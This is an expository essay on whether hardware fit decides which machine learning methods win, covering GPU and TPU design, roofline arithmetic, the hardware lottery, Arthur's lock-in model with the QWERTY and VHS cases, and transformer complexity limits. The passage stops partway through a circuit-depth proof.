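# Does hardware decide which machine learning methods win, and can it predict the next one?

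## What it means for a method to suit the hardware

Artificial intelligence research has gone through several paradigms, or families of methods that most researchers build on in a given period. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the leading paradigm was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as logical rules. Since the early 2010s, it has been deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from data. One explanation for these changes is that better ideas replaced worse ones. Another emphasizes hardware, holding that a method spreads because it runs fast on the chips people already own, while a method that runs slowly on them attracts few users and little money, so nobody improves it.

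Hardware fit is the share of a chip's peak speed that a method can use, given the operations and memory traffic it needs. Chip makers plan their products years ahead, so if fit selects methods, forecasters might find clues in those plans to which methods will come next. Judging whether they can requires knowing how a neural network uses a chip and what "selects" means.

### What a neural network computes

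A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, which passes through a series of layers. The most basic kind, a fully connected layer, computes each output by taking a weighted sum of all the inputs and then applying a simple step, such as replacing a negative result with zero. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. These can be written as a table, or matrix, and computing all 4,096 sums then means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs, or vector.

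Training is the search for good weights. The program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then uses backpropagation, working backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with new examples. When 512 inputs go through the layer together, they too form a matrix, so the layer's work is one product of two matrices. The backward pass adds two more products of the same size, one to pass the error to the previous layer and one to find the changes to the weights.

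Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the operations in training, because the simple steps between the products take little arithmetic. This holds for more than one kind of network. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists matrix products as a building block of fully connected layers, convolutional layers (which scan an image with a small set of weights) and recurrent layers (which read a sequence step by step). A chip that multiplies matrices quickly therefore gives neural networks in general an advantage over, say, rule-based programs, but it does not by itself determine which neural network will do best.

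### Processors, GPUs and TPUs

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, has relatively few, complex cores. Each can run almost any sequence of instructions quickly, including one full of branches and special cases. The circuitry that makes this possible takes up much of the chip, leaving less room for circuits that do arithmetic.

Designers of graphics processing units (GPUs) made the opposite trade-off. Drawing an image means repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels, so they filled the chip with simple arithmetic circuits that work side by side. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes the A100, a GPU for data centres with 108 multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor contains Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices directly, and the whole chip can do 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.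 Calculations that do not break down into matrix blocks have to run on its other, slower circuits. A GPU also needs many independent tasks, because it stays busy by switching to another task while one waits. The guide gives the example of a task that fetches 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. Run alone, that task leaves almost the entire GPU idle, even though it needs very little data from memory.

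GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are both accelerators, chips that do many simple operations at once, but TPUs are more specialised. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a TPU as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. The core is built around a grid of cells, 128 by 128 in most versions, that multiply and add. Weights load into the grid, inputs flow through it, and each cell passes its partial sum to its neighbour, so the chip can use a number in many operations after fetching it once. Having very few control circuits direct thousands of arithmetic units saves space and power, but it makes the chip awkward for programs whose next step depends on the data.

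### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the state, as its memory of what came before. At each step it multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the new word's numbers by another, adds the results, and applies a simple function f to get the new state (h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t))). The matrices stay the same at every step and the state never grows, so the ten-thousandth word takes no more computation than the tenth. The drawback is that the state after word 100 depends on the state after word 99, so with the usual kind of f, the steps must be computed in order even when extra processors are available.

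A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps no running state. For each position in the text it computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these proportions to compute a weighted average of the values. This operation is called attention, and a fully connected stage follows it at every position. During training the whole text is available, so the program can process all positions at once in a few large matrix products. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. A trained transformer also loses the parallelism across positions when it writes new text, because it has to finish each token (a word or piece of a word)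 before starting the next.

### The roofline rule

Most of the difference in fit comes down to two speeds, that of a chip's arithmetic and that of the traffic between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. The quantity that links them is arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations done per byte moved to or from memory. Slides from ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, state the roofline rule:

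attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the rule is a line that rises and then turns flat. The turning point is at an intensity equal to the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that intensity the circuits are idle some of the time because data arrives too slowly, and above it they run at full speed.

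Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the product needs n multiplications and about n additions. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes if each is a 16-bit number. The intensity is therefore 2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte, which grows with n. For n = 8,192, NVIDIA gives 2,730. When the chip multiplies one of these matrices by a single vector, it performs only 2n² operations but still has to read all n² entries of the matrix, or 2n² bytes. The intensity then stays just under 1, however large n becomes.

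The H100, a later NVIDIA GPU, has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to JAX's *All About Rooflines*, from the same textbook. (NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations, but that assumes matrices with zeros in a fixed pattern, and the figure for ordinary matrices is half that.) The turning point is therefore 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. The large matrix product is far above it. The product of a matrix and a vector, at one operation per byte, cannot exceed 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.34% of peak. The table applies the same H100 figures to four intensities from NVIDIA's manuals.

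| Calculation in 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Ceiling on an H100 (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 × 8,192 matrix times a matrix of the same size | 2,730 | 989 | 100% |
| Layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, batch of 512 | 315 | 989 | 100% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 matrix times an 8,192 × 128 matrix | 124 | 416 | 42% |
| Layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, batch of 1 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% |

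The layer with 1,024 inputs appears twice, with only the batch size changed. As long as the batch is small compared with the matrix, the intensity is roughly the number of tokens that go through the weights together. The JAX textbook gives the number needed for full speed as about 240 on one type of TPU and 298 on the H100. The tokens can come from one text or many. A transformer in training can therefore reach the threshold with a single text of 300 tokens, while a recurrent network needs about 300 texts side by side because it updates its state for only one token per text at a time. It still has to process the tokens of each text in sequence.

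Like the layer with a batch of 1, a transformer that writes text for one user is limited by how fast it can read its weights from memory. In an exercise in the JAX textbook, a model with 200 billion weights runs on 32 TPUs. Reading the weights takes about 10 milliseconds, so each token takes at least that long, however fast the arithmetic is. The transformer therefore suits the hardware mainly in training and when it serves many users at once.

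A method that suits one chip can still suit a cluster badly. Large models are spread over many chips, and the links between chips have their own roofline and are much slower than memory. The JAX textbook calculates that when one matrix product is split between two TPUs, the dimension along which the matrices are split must exceed 8,755 before arithmetic takes longer than communication.

The rule gives a ceiling, but actual utilisation (the share of peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves) also depends on details. H100s usually reach 80 to 85% of their stated peak, according to the same chapter. Small changes in a matrix's shape can have a large effect. In one case NVIDIA describes, widening a matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns roughly halves the speed on an A100, because the last few columns need a second round of work that leaves most of the chip idle. Programmers can sometimes increase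 speed by keeping data in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. On a TPU, that memory is about 22 times faster than the main memory, so an intensity of 10 to 20 is enough for full speed.

So how well a method suits the hardware depends partly on the method and partly on its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations on an accelerator. The introduction to JAX's textbook *How to Scale Your Model* says promising designs routinely fail either because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. Only the first reason is a fact about hardware, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

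### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is the best-known version of the argument that hardware helps decide which research ideas win. She uses "hardware lottery" to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker was a machine learning researcher at Google, and part of her complaint was that her colleagues mostly ignored hardware.

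She explains this neglect by the economics of chips. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so predictably that specialized designs were not worth their cost, because the next generation of ordinary chips soon caught up. Researchers came to take the hardware for granted. But CPUs and the programming languages of the time suited some ideas better than others. Symbolic AI worked well with Lisp and Prolog, which were built to handle logical expressions. Neural networks needed large matrix products, which CPUs computed slowly. Hooker says most of the algorithmic components of deep networks were in place by the end of the 1980s, but the networks were widely accepted only three decades later, after researchers had repurposed GPUs from video games to neural networks.

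Her worry about the present is the opposite. Chips have become specialised again, this time for neural networks, which makes other methods more expensive to try. She estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and is worth the investment only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chip makers therefore build for methods that already have a market. Her example of a method that suffers as a result is the capsule network, a computer vision design whose unusual operations run tolerably on CPUs but badly on accelerators.

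Hooker acknowledges that data are scarce because "it is hard to model the counterfactual" of how an idea would have fared on different hardware. If a method ran badly and failed, that does not show that it would have succeeded on a chip that suited it. Her main case is neural networks, and we know that hardware held them back because they later won. If an idea never recovered, we would not have that evidence to tell us whether hardware held it back or it deserved to lose.

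### Three claims about fit

People who cite the hardware lottery often run together claims that need quite different evidence.

The mildest claim is that fit affects when a method succeeds, because a good idea can't succeed until a machine can run it. To support this, it is enough to show that a method existed, failed because machines were too slow, and succeeded once suitable chips arrived. Hooker's history of neural networks is evidence of this kind. Strictly speaking, it falls outside her own definition, since in her account the method that finally won had the merit all along.

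A stronger claim is that hardware fit decides which of two otherwise equal methods wins. Suppose two methods would learn about equally well from the same number of operations, but one gets five times as many operations per second from the same chip. Its users can train larger models on more data for the same money, and more researchers will work on it. Testing the claim requires comparing methods at equal numbers of operations and then at equal time or cost, to see whether a gap appears only in the second comparison.

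The strongest claim is that a worse method can beat a better one because it suits the hardware better. This claim is what makes the word "lottery" a criticism, and it is the hardest to establish. The long lead of symbolic AI is not clear evidence for it, because nobody could train a network with many layers to do useful work on the machines of the 1970s. Calling neural networks the better method at that time means judging them by results from chips that did not yet exist.

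### Whether cost is part of merit

That difficulty leads to a general objection, that Hooker's definition contrasts two things nobody can cleanly separate: a method's merit and its fit to the hardware. People always run methods on machines, and a method that matches another's accuracy for a tenth of the money is better for almost any purpose. The introduction to the JAX textbook takes this for granted when it calls a 20% gain on benchmarks irrelevant if it comes with a 20% loss of efficiency. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind present the same argument in order to question it, in a post for Computer Architecture Today, the blog of a professional society for chip designers. According to this argument, deep learning won fairly because it delivered results when people ran it on big machines.

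The objection is sound as far as it goes, but if a method's merit includes how fast it runs, then which method is better depends on the chip. Suppose method A reaches a given accuracy with half the operations of method B, but runs at 10% of the chip's peak speed while B runs at 50%. B then finishes in two-fifths of the time A takes. On a chip where both ran at 50% of peak speed, A would finish in half the time B takes.

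The intensity needed for full speed has risen on newer NVIDIA chips. An older GPU, the V100, needs 139 operations per byte by NVIDIA's figures, while the H100 needs about 295. A calculation with an intensity of 150 could therefore run at full speed on the V100 but at only about half of the H100's full speed. A glossary by the cloud company Modal reports that the highest threshold among NVIDIA's data-centre chips rose again with the next generation, Blackwell.

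Methods also influence which chips get built. Computer Architecture Today describes a loop in which hardware suits certain algorithms, those algorithms dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. The leading method therefore runs efficiently on current hardware partly because its lead prompted companies to design chips for it. Economists call this lock-in, where users keep choosing a technology because it is already ahead.

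Some of the advantage would survive on almost any machine, though. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations on n² numbers, whatever the chip, and few other algorithms do so much work on so little data. As long as moving data takes more time or energy than calculating, methods built on large matrix products will have an edge. The accidental part must come from other things, such as which of several matrix-based methods got good kernels first, or how much faster designers made arithmetic than memory.

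The reversal claim survives the objection if it is restated to say that a method lost even though it would have given better results for the money on a chip that someone could have built at similar expense. This version is clear enough, but it is hard to test because, like Hooker's counterfactual, it concerns a chip that nobody built. The claims about timing and ties are easier to test because existing chips are enough.

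### Computation in general, or some kinds of it

In *The Bitter Lesson*, published the year before Hooker's essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew a different conclusion from much the same history. He argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that use ever more computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the steady fall in the cost of computation. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computing won a competition in the 1970s against systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale with computation without limit.

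On Sutton's account, the winning methods won because they could use a resource that was bound to become plentiful, so someone who understood this could have predicted their success rather than putting it down to luck. But Sutton treats computation as a single resource that gets cheaper, while Hooker argues that it gets much cheaper for some operations than for others. The published figures support her. From the V100 to the H100, peak 16-bit speed rose almost eightfold, from 125 to 989 trillion operations per second, while memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold, from 0.9 to 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A method made of large matrix products therefore gained about twice as much as one limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

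In each of Sutton's cases, a method that uses a lot of computation and little built-in knowledge beats one that uses less computation and more built-in knowledge. Recurrent networks and transformers are both general learning methods, so the bitter lesson can't be used to rank them without knowing which can use more computation, and that depends on the chip. Sutton mentions in passing that even his chess example involved special hardware.

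Later events are consistent with both essays. In 2020 Hooker doubted that making networks ever larger would keep producing worthwhile gains, and cited an image classifier whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80% when its number of weights nearly doubled. Five years later the JAX textbook described a field in which scaling had pushed models to the limits of the hardware and the transformer had displaced nearly every other design. Sutton's readers can see this as his lesson at work, but a hardware lottery would look roughly the same to people working in the field.

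### What a forecaster could do with this

If hardware fit determines when a method succeeds, a forecaster should list the known methods that still lack a suitable machine and watch for one to appear. If fit only decides between methods of similar merit, the forecaster should compare how well each candidate would use the chips on their way to market. Forecasters can know something about those chips in advance, because design takes two to three years. But the JAX textbook points out that designers have to guess what algorithms will look like when the chips arrive. Their plans may therefore only repeat what the industry already believes about future methods. If fit can make a worse method beat a better one, an early accident may have shaped both the chips and the methods developed since. Hardware trends would then point to the current leader whether or not something better was possible.

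A prediction can be about the next paradigm or the next driver, which is the factor that contributes most to AI progress in a period, such as larger training runs. The driver can change while the paradigm stays the same. For both, the practical question is whether someone who knew a given year's chips, and those already being designed, could have predicted what would come next.

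## Economic models of lock-in and what they say about prediction

Some technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that they become more useful as more people use them. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall suggested that when several firms compete under these conditions, the market goes to whichever gets a good start, but he couldn't work out which firm that would be. In the early 1980s W. Brian Arthur found a way to study the question by modeling adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns*, a page on his website, that four leading journals rejected his paper on this work over six years.

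His model is the usual source for the claim that accidents can decide which technology wins. A forecaster can also use it to calculate each technology's odds of winning, and therefore how large an advantage, such as hardware fit, would have to be before they could predict the winner.

### Two technologies and a line of adopters

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Each adopter keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and stay with it. Half the adopters, the R types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S types, naturally prefer B. Both types also care how many people have already chosen each technology (nA and nB).

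| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s are the value that each earlier adoption adds, and they are positive when returns increase. In a survey of path dependence for EH.net, the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapts figures from Arthur's later article. At the start, an R type gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and an S type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff.

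An observer knows all these numbers but not whose equipment will wear out next, so to the observer each new adopter is equally likely to be an R or an S. Let d be A's lead, nA − nB. While d is small, each R raises it by one and each S lowers it by one, so it follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses.

The walk changes when one type gives up its natural favourite. An S type chooses A once aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB, which happens when d is greater than (bS − aS)/s. Both types then choose A, so A's lead can only grow. This makes the threshold an absorbing barrier, one the walk cannot recross. Similarly, R types switch to B when d falls below −(aR − bR)/r. With Puffert's figures, both barriers are at a lead of 20. The walk is certain to reach one of them eventually, and all later adopters then choose the same technology.

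If adoption doesn't affect the payoffs, both types always choose their favourites and the market ends up evenly split. If adoption lowers the payoffs, as when a growing industry bids up the price of its inputs, the barriers push the walk back towards the middle and the market again splits evenly. The order of arrival has a lasting effect only when returns increase with adoption.

### The chance that A wins

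Write U for the distance up to A's barrier, (bS − aS)/s, and L for the distance down to B's, (aR − bR)/r. Since each step is equally likely to go up or down, the average lead stays at zero throughout. If P is the chance that A wins, the walk ends at U with probability P and at −L with probability 1 − P. The average of these two endings must also be zero:

P·U − (1 − P)·L = 0, so P = L / (U + L)

Substituting the two distances and multiplying top and bottom by r·s gives

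P = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

The direction makes sense, because a stronger preference for A among R types moves B's barrier further away and raises A's chance. Readers who look up the formula may find it the wrong way round. The 1983 paper has the other term in the numerator and a sign error, and correcting the sign gives B's chance instead of A's. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online mathematical appendix, derives the same barriers but also swaps the chances of A and B.

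Hardware fit can enter this formula as a bonus that everyone gets from choosing A. Suppose each type values its favourite at 2 more than the rival, and each adoption adds 0.2 to the adopted technology's payoff. The barriers are then at +10 and −10, and A has a 50% chance of winning. Now suppose A runs better on the available chips, which adds 1 to its payoff for everyone. The R types' preference for A grows to 3 and the S types' preference for B shrinks to 1. The barriers move to +5 and −15, and A wins 75% of the time. If the bonus is greater than 2, even the first S type chooses A, so A always wins.

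### How a small bias becomes a safe prediction

Fit might instead change how many adopters start out preferring A. If a share p naturally prefers A and a share q prefers B, the walk drifts towards the larger group. For barriers at +N and −N, the standard formula for a gambler's ruin gives

P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^N)

With barriers at +10 and −10, A wins 50% of the time if half of adopters naturally prefer it, about 88% of the time if 55% do, and about 98% of the time if 60% do.

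| Lead needed for lock-in | 50% prefer A | 51% prefer A | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adopters | 50% | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| 10 adopters | 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 30 adopters | 50% | 77% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Lock-in does not by itself make the winner unpredictable. A small bias toward one option gives it a slight advantage at each step, and if lock-in takes many steps, these advantages add up and outweigh the effect of chance in the order of events.

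The lead a technology needs for lock-in equals the strength of an adopter's natural preference divided by the benefit that each adoption adds. If that benefit is large, a few early choices can lock in a winner before chance averages out, so knowing which technology has the broader appeal helps a forecaster little. If the benefit is small, lock-in comes later and usually favours the technology with the broader appeal. Winners are therefore hardest to predict in fields where popularity matters most, even though lock-in comes soonest there.

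A forecaster can also update a prediction as adoption proceeds. If adopters are equally likely to choose either technology and the barriers are at 10, a technology that leads by 5 has a 75% chance of winning. But if 55% of adopters prefer A, then A has an almost two-in-three chance of winning even when it trails by 5. An early lead is therefore weak evidence when the trailing technology has a known advantage.

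After lock-in, it is easy to predict what adopters will choose but hard to change their choice. In the example with a benefit of 0.2 per adoption, an S type gets 18 more from A than from B once A leads by 100. A subsidy for B would have to exceed 18 to win over even one adopter, and the required subsidy grows with each new choice of A.

### Arthur's limiting cases

If all adopters are of one type, the first picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at the start. That makes it still more attractive to the second, and later adopters make the same choice. The order of adopters no longer matters, and anyone who knows the payoffs can predict the winner, but the winner may be the worse technology. Puffert reproduces an example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Technology A's payoff is 10 for the first adopter and rises by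 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. B would have the higher payoff if each had more than 30 adopters, but everyone chooses A. By the table's figures, a hundred adopters would receive 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B.

Returns may also level off. Once engineers have learned most of what they can about a technology, another adopter adds almost nothing. If the total benefit of popularity is smaller than the S types' natural preference for B, they will not switch, however large the other technology's lead. Both technologies then survive, each with the users it suits best.

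In the case Arthur considers most common in practice, people adopt a technology because it suits present conditions, but by the time conditions change, they have built too much around it to switch. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. In the model, this corresponds to a run of R types followed only by S types. In machine learning, it would mean that a method won because it suited one generation of chips and stayed dominant on later chips that suited a rival better.

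### Applying the model to machine learning

In machine learning, the adopters are research groups and companies choosing a design for their next model. Each project that uses a design tends to leave behind faster kernels, known training settings, and engineers who have worked with it. Demand for the design also gives chip makers a reason to build for it. The two types of adopter could be groups that train on short texts, which might naturally prefer a transformer, and groups that process very long sequences, which might prefer a network whose memory stays the same size. Hardware fit would then either make a design more attractive to every group or explain why most groups prefer the same design from the start.

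Arthur also suggests a variant in which adoption only raises the chance that somebody improves a technology. This is closer to how research works, since a popular method may go years without a fast kernel, while a single enthusiast may write one for an obscure method. In this variant, chance affects which technologies get improved as well as the order in which adopters arrive.

Several features of the field don't match the model, and they affect prediction in different ways:

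- Researchers can redesign a method. Arthur notes that technologies change form as they spread, but in his model a technology improves only through adoption. A small team can rewrite a recurrent network so that it trains in parallel, which improves its hardware fit before anyone else has adopted it. Researchers can also put parts of two methods into one model, a kind of market sharing that the model leaves out.
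- A company can subsidise a method. Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to all and that nobody owns or promotes them. A company with enough money can pay for kernels and large training runs for a method that is behind, without waiting for other adopters.
- Adopters differ in size. If each choice moves the lead by 5 and lock-in needs a lead of 10, two net decisions settle the race. A 55% preference for A then gives it only a 60% chance, not 88%.
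- Improvements spill over. Faster matrix multiplication helps every method that uses it. If half the benefit of each adoption of A also goes to B, and the reverse, the lead needed for lock-in doubles from 10 to 20. A 55% preference then gives A a 98% chance.
- Groups choose again for each new model, while Arthur's adopters choose once. A lead in current use can therefore shrink, although kernels and skills from past projects remain.

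The 88% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the benefit of one more adoption of the transformer, or the share of groups that would choose it if both designs were equally well developed. It is safer to rely on the model's qualitative result that a shared advantage matters more when lock-in is slow and there are many adopters.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists have argued about lock-in mostly through one historical case, the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it to introduce path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as present conditions. Christopher Sholes and his partners arrived at the layout by trial and error while trying to stop their machine's type bars from jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 such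 machines in the United States. Rival machines without type bars did not jam, and they used a layout with ten letters in one row that were enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their makers began offering QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists could use it, and a typist's training was worth more if many offices had the right machine. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made others more likely to learn QWERTY. Retraining people was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine had become cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Chips take years to design, so in machine learning the hardware is usually slower to change than the methods, and the methods have more reason to adapt to it.

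David went further and claimed that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s, recovered the cost within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in 1990. As Puffert relates, they showed that the experiments were dubious, cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, and concluded that retraining would never recover its cost.

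Their theoretical objection came five years later. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, early choices have lasting effects but do no harm. If two video formats are equally good, it doesn't matter which becomes the standard.
- In the second degree, people later regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better when the choice was made.
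- In the third degree, a better outcome was feasible and somebody knew or could have known it, but the market still missed it.

They argue that only the third degree is a market failure, and that it should be rare. In Arthur's example with a single type of adopter, someone who knows that B will eventually yield higher returns could buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it, and recover the money from later ones. The owner of B can outbid the owner of A because B creates more value in total. The inferior technology wins only if the people who know B is better fail to act on a chance to profit.

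According to Puffert, David replied that the third degree makes no sense on close examination and that the critics had mistaken what the debate was about. Puffert himself answers that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight. Adopters choose before anyone knows how much the alternatives will eventually be worth, so no owner knows which technology to subsidize. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of who taught touch typing. He accepts that switching keyboards would not be worth the cost, but quotes the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

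The critics seem right that David overstated the waste, but Puffert also seems right that this does not settle whether history determined which keyboard won. His point about foresight also applies to machine learning, where a method's results at a small scale may be a poor guide to its results with a thousand times more computation. So if a better method did lose, the loss would probably be of the second degree.

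These degrees classify harm, but a forecaster needs to know how predictable an outcome is. Predictability and efficiency are separate in Arthur's cases, although Liebowitz and Margolis connect them when they describe the standard model of economics as producing "efficient, and therefore predictable, outcomes". With one type of adopter, the outcome is perfectly predictable and can be inefficient. With two equally good video formats and equal numbers of buyers on each side, buyers lose little whichever format wins, but no one can predict which it will be. Establishing whether transformers were the best available design would therefore not establish whether anyone could have predicted their success.

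More recent work suggests that QWERTY suited the hardware of its time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) examines how the layout arranged the type bars of early typewriters, which jammed when neighbouring bars moved in quick succession. In a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words, consecutive letters fell on neighbouring bars 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore much the better layout for the machine of 1873, and Galbraith and Kay conclude that it was no accident of history. This would explain why Sholes chose it, but not why it outlasted the type bars. Explaining that still requires something like David's account of trained typists, and the whole story then resembles Arthur's common case of a good choice that outlives the conditions that made it good.

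### Telling predictable from unpredictable lock-in

Lock-in is predictable if someone who knew the adopters' needs and the technologies' advantages before the race could have named the winner with good odds. If the winner instead depended on the order of events, which that person could not have known, lock-in is unpredictable, and measuring the starting point more precisely would not help. Page points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that path dependence is different from sensitivity to initial conditions. Arthur's walk always starts from zero, and later events decide the winner.

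One race gives little evidence about whether the winner had an advantage. With barriers at 10, A would win 88% of the time if 55% of adopters naturally preferred it, and 50% of the time if it had no advantage. A single victory is therefore less than twice as likely with the advantage as without it, but five victories in five independent races would be about 17 times as likely. The most informative observation is thus whether the same kind of technology keeps winning when the race starts again with different adopters.

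Railways come close to such an experiment. Puffert traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, to the mining tramway where the engineer George Stephenson had gained his experience. His rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester line proposed 5 feet 6 inches. In other regions, the first choice of gauge often depended on which engineer was in charge, and by the 1870s six gauges were in wide use in North America alone. Later lines nearly always copied their neighbours. An observer in 1830 could have predicted that connected lines would come to share a gauge, but not which gauge each region would get.

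Keyboards have varied much less. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the related layouts of other countries, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, were efficient adaptations to local needs. Their similarity would be evidence for predictability if the countries had started independently, but they adapted an existing layout. Machine learning has the same problem. If transformers win in language and then in computer vision, the second win is not fully independent, because the kernels and skills from the first carry over.

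A technology with a known advantage can also overtake one with a head start. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in 1977. RCA had already said publicly that a home recorder needed at least two hours of recording time. Its first model offered four, twice as much as Betamax, and according to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Puffert cites research showing that manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS because they expected it to win. Many buyers' preference for longer recording time seems to have overcome Betamax's early lead, and increasing returns made the result permanent. Someone who knew what buyers wanted could have made a fair prediction in 1977, though perhaps not in 1975, when Sony believed they would prefer a smaller cassette.

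Testing whether hardware fit predicts the winner requires measurements taken before either method becomes popular. A popular method's speed on a chip reflects the work its users have put into it, so a later comparison will favour the winner however it won. An observer would have to compare the methods when both had received similar effort, record which one suited the chips better, and see how often that one went on to win. A change of hardware provides a further check. If a rival takes the lead when new chips suit it better, forecasters can learn something from chip makers' plans. If the old leader stays in front on chips that suit it badly, increasing returns are keeping it there, and the safer forecast is that it will continue to lead.

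## What parallel training gives up: results from complexity theory

The limits on what a method can compute don't depend on how popular it is, unlike its speed. Researchers have used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to identify problems that a transformer probably cannot solve in general, whatever weights training finds. These limits come from the same parallelism that makes transformers suit GPUs. If hardware favours parallel methods, those methods may share a weakness, and a forecaster who knew it might work out what a later method would need to add.

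### Why a fixed number of layers matters

Theorists usually model parallel computation as a circuit. The inputs are bits, and each gate computes a simple function of the inputs or of earlier gates' outputs. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures time because gates that don't depend on each other can work simultaneously. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1.

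TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Each input length n has its own circuit, and the number of gates may grow like n² or n⁵ but not like 2ⁿ, while the depth stays under a limit that does not depend on n. With enough processors, a problem in TC0 therefore takes about as long for a million bits as for ten. Adding n numbers is in TC0, and so is checking whether most of the bits are 1, which a single threshold gate can do.

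Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each stored value grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, so this precision is enough to point to any position but not to pack the whole text into one value.

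The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit:

- Comparing one query with one key means computing a function of two short strings of bits. If each has 10 bits, there are about a million combinations, and a table can list the answer for each. The table grows only polynomially with n, and a circuit of depth 3 can look up the answer.
- Attention then adds up n scores. A threshold circuit can do this in some constant depth, s.
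- Dividing each score by the total and multiplying by the value takes another table of depth 3.
- Adding the n results takes depth s again, and the fully connected stage takes a final table of depth 3.

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2s. A transformer with L layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L, where the extra 3 is for reading the input. A longer text makes the circuit wider but adds no sequential steps, because the depth formula does not include the text's length.

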